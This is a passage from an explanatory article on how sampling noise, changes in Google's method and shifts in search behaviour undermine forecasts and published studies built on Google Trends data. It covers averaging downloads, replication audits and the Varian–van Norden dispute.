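Even a little sampling noise can remove much of an index's gain over a baseline. In the earlier example with flu figures one week old, adding an index with a correlation of 0.95 with the target cut the squared error by 25%. Suppose that index was noise-free, and sampling then adds enough noise that two downloads of it have a correlation of 0.90. The index's correlation with the target falls from 0.95 to 0.90, and its correlation with last week's figure falls from 0.94 to 0.89. The partial correlation drops from 0.50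 to 0.36, and the cut in squared error drops from 25% to 13%. The gain halves because the index and last week's figure mostly carry the same information, and a little noise can obscure the small part that only the index carries.

### Models built on a single download

Medeiros and Pires warn that sampling variation can mislead a forecaster who downloads the search data only once, either by hiding a useful search term or by making a useless one look good.

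They tested the first risk in a simulation with 20 economic search terms. In each of 1,000 rounds, they built an artificial target from five of the terms plus random noise, then used LASSO, a regression method that drops weak predictors, to identify which terms they had used. LASSO classified 51% to 68% of the terms correctly, depending on the set-up, when the target came from one download and the predictors from another, and 65% to 76% when both came from averages of seven downloads.

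Medeiros and Pires then nowcast cases of severe acute respiratory syndrome in Brazil, which in 2020 were closely linked to COVID-19. The official figures arrived about two weeks late. They fitted the model to searches such as "COVID symptoms" from February to May 2020 and ran it to the end of the year, once for each of eight downloads of the search data and once for their average. The table gives the RMSE in people per day.

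| Target | Average of eight downloads | Best single download | Mean of the eight single results | Worst single download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cases | 889 | 901 | 1,058 | 1,341 |
| New deaths | 149 | 144 | 159 | 175 |

In predicting cases, the worst download had an error 51% larger than the average of eight, although these were some of the most popular searches of the year. A researcher who used that download would have judged searches much less useful than one who used the best download. The models contained no past case figures, so the test doesn't show whether searches would have improved on a baseline.

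### Averaging and its limits in live use

Researchers usually reduce sampling error by averaging several downloads. If the samples are independent, the average of m downloads has an error √m times smaller than that of a single download. Medeiros and Pires found that two separate averages of seven downloads of "GDP growth" had a correlation of 0.92 in Brazil and 0.95 in the United States.

The number of downloads a researcher needs depends on how popular the search term is. Cebrián and Domenech simulated an index from a known series with a rising trend and a seasonal wave. In the sample, a popular term averaged 200 searches per period and a rare one 20. The average of ten downloads of the popular term had a correlation of 0.997 with the true series. The average of 20 downloads of the rare term fitted less well, which makes sense because it used about 400 searches per period, compared with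 2,000 for the popular term. In 2024 they proposed a measure of how many downloads a given series needs.

Live forecasters can average fewer samples, because Google draws only one new sample a day. Collecting eight samples of a finished week takes at least a week, which in Brazil would have used up half of the two-week lead. A researcher working years later can collect as many as they like, so a historical test with averaged data can look more accurate than any forecast that was possible at the time. Fresher data may also deviate more, according to a researcher quoted in Horizons' *Can we really use Google data for research?*

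Averaging also changes the scale. In the simulation, a single download of the rare term ran from 18 to 100, but the average of 20 downloads ran only from 27 to 81. Noise moves the peak to different periods in different downloads, so the average never reaches 100. A value of 90 would be an ordinary high in a single download but would exceed every value in the averaged series. Fitting a model on averaged history and then feeding it one fresh download therefore mixes two scales. The model will also give the fresh value too much weight, because its coefficient comes from less noisy data. A fair backtest would use as many downloads for each week as a forecaster could have collected by the deadline.

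Djorno and colleagues combined many rare terms in one request, which reduces noise without the wait because each sample contains more relevant searches. For long daily series, Eichenauer and colleagues wrote trendecon, an R package that requests the same term several times at daily, weekly and monthly frequency, then adjusts the daily values to preserve the long-term trend.

*Evaluating single-sample Google Trends research studies*, by Raubenheimer, Buckley and colleagues, reports that only a handful of several thousand studies used more than one sample.

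### Published results on new downloads

The largest audit so far covers economics. In *When Samples Shape Significance*, Ale, Islam and colleagues (2026) examined 24 papers that used Google Trends and were published in leading journals between 2015 and August 2025. They downloaded each paper's search data on 40 different days and repeated the original analysis each time, producing 3,640 new versions of 91 results.

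The new t-statistics were smaller than the published ones 70% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the published results were typical draws. On average, they shrank by 31%. Of the new results, 55% were significant at the 5% level, compared with 85% of the originals, and 9% had the opposite sign. Estimated effects were 12% smaller and standard errors 40% larger.

In 11 papers, every original result and every new version was significant. Eight papers lost much of their significance, and none gained any. The losses were largest in papers that used daily data or whose downloads agreed poorly with one another, as expected if sampling noise caused them.

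Ale and colleagues conclude that lucky samples are more likely to get published. That is plausible, but many of the original downloads were probably years old, and Google has changed its data since then. The weaker results could also come from a change in method that affects all 40 new downloads alike. Most of the 24 papers tried to explain search volumes rather than use them as predictors, so the 31% does not carry over directly to forecasts. Forecasts built on popular terms may hold up better. ARGO's advantage, for example, persisted on average across 25 downloads.

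### Changes in Google's method

Google's charts carry notes, dated 2011, 2016 and 2022, about improvements to its geographical assignment and data collection. Such improvements can harm a forecasting model, because the numbers before and after them are not measured in the same way.

Myburgh (2022), in *Infodemiologists Beware*, measured the last of these changes by chance. In June 2022 he had downloaded weekly data on 421 topics in 30 countries from Google's restricted interface for health research, before Google announced by email that it would use a more comprehensive sample. The change took effect on 18 July and altered all data from 1 January 2022 onwards. Myburgh repeated the download four days later. The median correlation between the old and new versions was about 0.96 for each of the years 2019 to 2021 but 0.26 for the first months of 2022, when the new values were generally higher.

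Part of that drop may come from the shorter period. The 2022 data cover about 20 weeks, which leaves out most of the seasonal swings that raise a full year's correlation. Comparing them with the same weeks of 2019 would have been fairer. But a short period cannot explain the higher values, which could appear as a rise in illness in a model whose fitting window includes January 2022. The access date also matters, because a forecaster working in June 2022 had different data from a researcher who tested the same weeks in August.

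Google's search data changed again in early 2024. Every two weeks, Djorno and colleagues downloaded the same 161 flu terms and topics for 52 places. On 11 February, 64% of the values were zeros, which Google reports when there are too few searches. On 25 February, 84% were zeros, and by 21 April, 87% were. Two more weeks of data cannot raise the share of zeros that much in a record going back to 2004, so Google must have replaced more than half of the usable values for past weeks with zeros. Djorno and colleagues suspect another update to Google's system, but when they checked in September 2024, the charts noted only the three earlier changes.

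The 161 terms come from ARGO's original lists. Anyone who now rebuilds a state-level flu model from those terms will have far less data than researchers had before February 2024, and may wrongly conclude that the older results were exaggerated.

### Changes in how people search

Searches can also change while Google's method stays the same. Health scares and Google's own search suggestions probably both contributed to the errors of Google Flu Trends. Google's search blog reported 86 changes to search in June and July 2012 alone, according to a count by Lazer's team that van Norden cites in *Big Data and Fake Forecasts*.

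Google says it may deliberately leave irregular or spam searches in the Trends data, because removing those searches would show spammers that it had detected them. A forecaster therefore cannot be sure that a sudden spike reflects real interest. This matters most for terms with few real searches, where a small amount of automated traffic would have a larger effect.

The newest change is that people can ask AI chatbots questions they would once have typed into a search engine, and those questions never enter the data. Because the index measures shares of all searches, this shift moves it only if some kinds of search decline faster than others. If a tenth of all searches moved to chatbots but three-tenths of symptom searches did, the share of symptom searches would fall to 0.7 ÷ 0.9 of its old level, a drop of 22%, with no change in how many people are ill.

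A slow decline in symptom searches would do limited harm to a model refitted every week, since the coefficient can rise to compensate. But having fewer of these searches in the sample also adds noise and zeros, which refitting cannot fix. A sudden shift, for instance after the launch of a popular health assistant, would cause errors until refitting corrected for it.

None of the audits described here measured the effect. A study could do so by comparing symptom searches with emergency department visits for the same symptoms, year by year. A steady fall in searches per visit would suggest that people were asking elsewhere, but the study would have to account for the changes of 2022 and 2024, which could also alter the ratio.

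### Reproducing a published test

Reproducing a search-based forecast depends mainly on whether the original researchers kept their data. In *Replicating "Predicting the present with Google trends"*, Coupé (2018) tried to reproduce Varian and Choi's model of US car sales. The table shows the share of variance in sales that the model explained (adjusted R²) on the data used to fit it. The last column shows the proportion by which search data reduced the unexplained variance.

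| Data | Without searches | With searches | Cut in unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varian and Choi's saved data, 2004 to June 2011 | 0.711 | 0.808 | 34% |
| New download, same period | 0.714 | 0.783 | 24% |
| New download, to July 2017 | 0.847 | 0.864 | 11% |
| New Zealand, to June 2011 | 0.482 | 0.528 | 9% |
| New Zealand, to July 2017 | 0.767 | 0.772 | 2% |

Coupé matched the published numbers exactly using the saved data and code. When he downloaded the data again, he got similar coefficients and judged the difference small, though the searches' contribution shrank by more than a quarter. Official sales figures had also changed slightly, so changes in the search data may not explain the whole drop. Extending the period weakened the result further, which fits Varian and Choi's own finding that searches improved predictions most during the recession.

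The same paper's unemployment data caused a sharper dispute. Van Norden downloaded the index again in October 2016 and filtered it as Varian and Choi had done. His series was essentially uncorrelated with theirs. He guessed that Google had begun removing slow movements, such as business cycles, from its data.

Varian, in *Can Google Trends Data Be Replicated?*, replied with a chart of the 2011 and 2017 versions of the welfare and unemployment category. After rescaling, they had nearly the same shape, including the jump at the start of the recession. That jump is strong evidence against van Norden's guess, because a filter that removed business cycles would have removed it. But Varian compared the unfiltered series, whose large seasonal swings and recession jump make any two versions look alike. A model with past values has to use the smaller movements that remain after filtering, and he did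 not report how well those matched. Both economists could therefore be right about the series they compared.

Varian advised researchers to save the data when they estimate their models, but many have not. Ale and colleagues found 73 papers in leading economics journals that used Google Trends but could audit only 24 of them. Most of the others lacked the data or code needed to repeat the analysis, and for some the auditors could not work out the exact query. A usable record would contain the downloaded files, their dates, and the exact term, place, period and category of each request.

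Even with good records, researchers cannot repeat some tests because data from Google's interface for health research may not be shared, and they cannot repeat others because Google Correlate ended in 2019. They can still reuse ARGO's published lists of terms, but they cannot check how the model would have done with terms chosen a year earlier, or update the lists by the same method. They also cannot run Zhong and Raghib's trading rule on newer data.
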